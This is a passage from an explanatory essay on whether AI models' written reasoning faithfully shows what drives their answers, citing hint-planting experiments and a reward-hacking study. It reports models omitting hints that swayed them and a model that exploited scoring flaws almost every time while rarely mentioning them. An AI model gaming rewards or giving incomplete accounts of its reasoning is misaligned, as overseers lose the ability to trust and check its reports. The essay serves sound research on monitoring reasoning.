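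One way to test the faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning is to plant an influence on its answer and check whether the reasoning includes it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer with the hint present, the hint had probably affected its choice, and faithful reasoning should have included it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

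Researchers also trained a model in six environments where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the environments it mentioned the flaw in less than 2% of its written reasoning. The models tested date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

A model that leaves out the hint has given an incomplete account, but the steps it did write may still have influenced its answer. A low rate of mentioning the hint is therefore good evidence that we can't rely on the text to include everything that mattered, but weaker evidence that the text had no effect on the answer. The test also covers only influences that researchers thought to plant.

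Conversely, the text can be wrong when the action is right. Suppose a model playing noughts and crosses misdescribes the board in its written plan and then makes the best possible move. If the move depended on that description, it would be right only by luck. If this happened often, something other than the description would have to be guiding the choice.

Defenders of written reasoning can reply that these tests mostly use influences a model can act on without writing anything down. A model that copies a hinted answer, for example, need not mention the hint. If a task is too hard for the model to do without writing, the text has to contribute something, so it is better evidence of what produced the action than text added for show. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) offers some theoretical support, arguing that reinforcement learning leads an agent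 to "think" before acting when this improves the action it finally takes.

However, a model doesn't always need to write out its reasoning to answer a hard question. Chen, Benton and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on the harder of their two sets of questions. This is consistent with the reply, which depends on whether the model needs to write in order to use the information. A hint can make a hard question easy, and the model can use it without writing. Even when a model does need to write, the extra text might help mainly by giving it more computation before it answers, so we can't assume that the model uses the words with their usual meaning.

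We can test this by editing the text, much as Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban plan. The robot's task is so short that a language model could probably choose the key without writing anything. Suppose instead that it must open twelve doors whose keys are in different rooms, and that it fails if it can't write notes. If we change the location of door 7's key in its notes from the kitchen to the hall, and the robot then goes to the hall for that key but otherwise acts as before, we have good evidence that it went there because of the note's content. The notes could still leave out other influences. For example, the porter may never appear in them, even if the robot would have called him for a lower fee.
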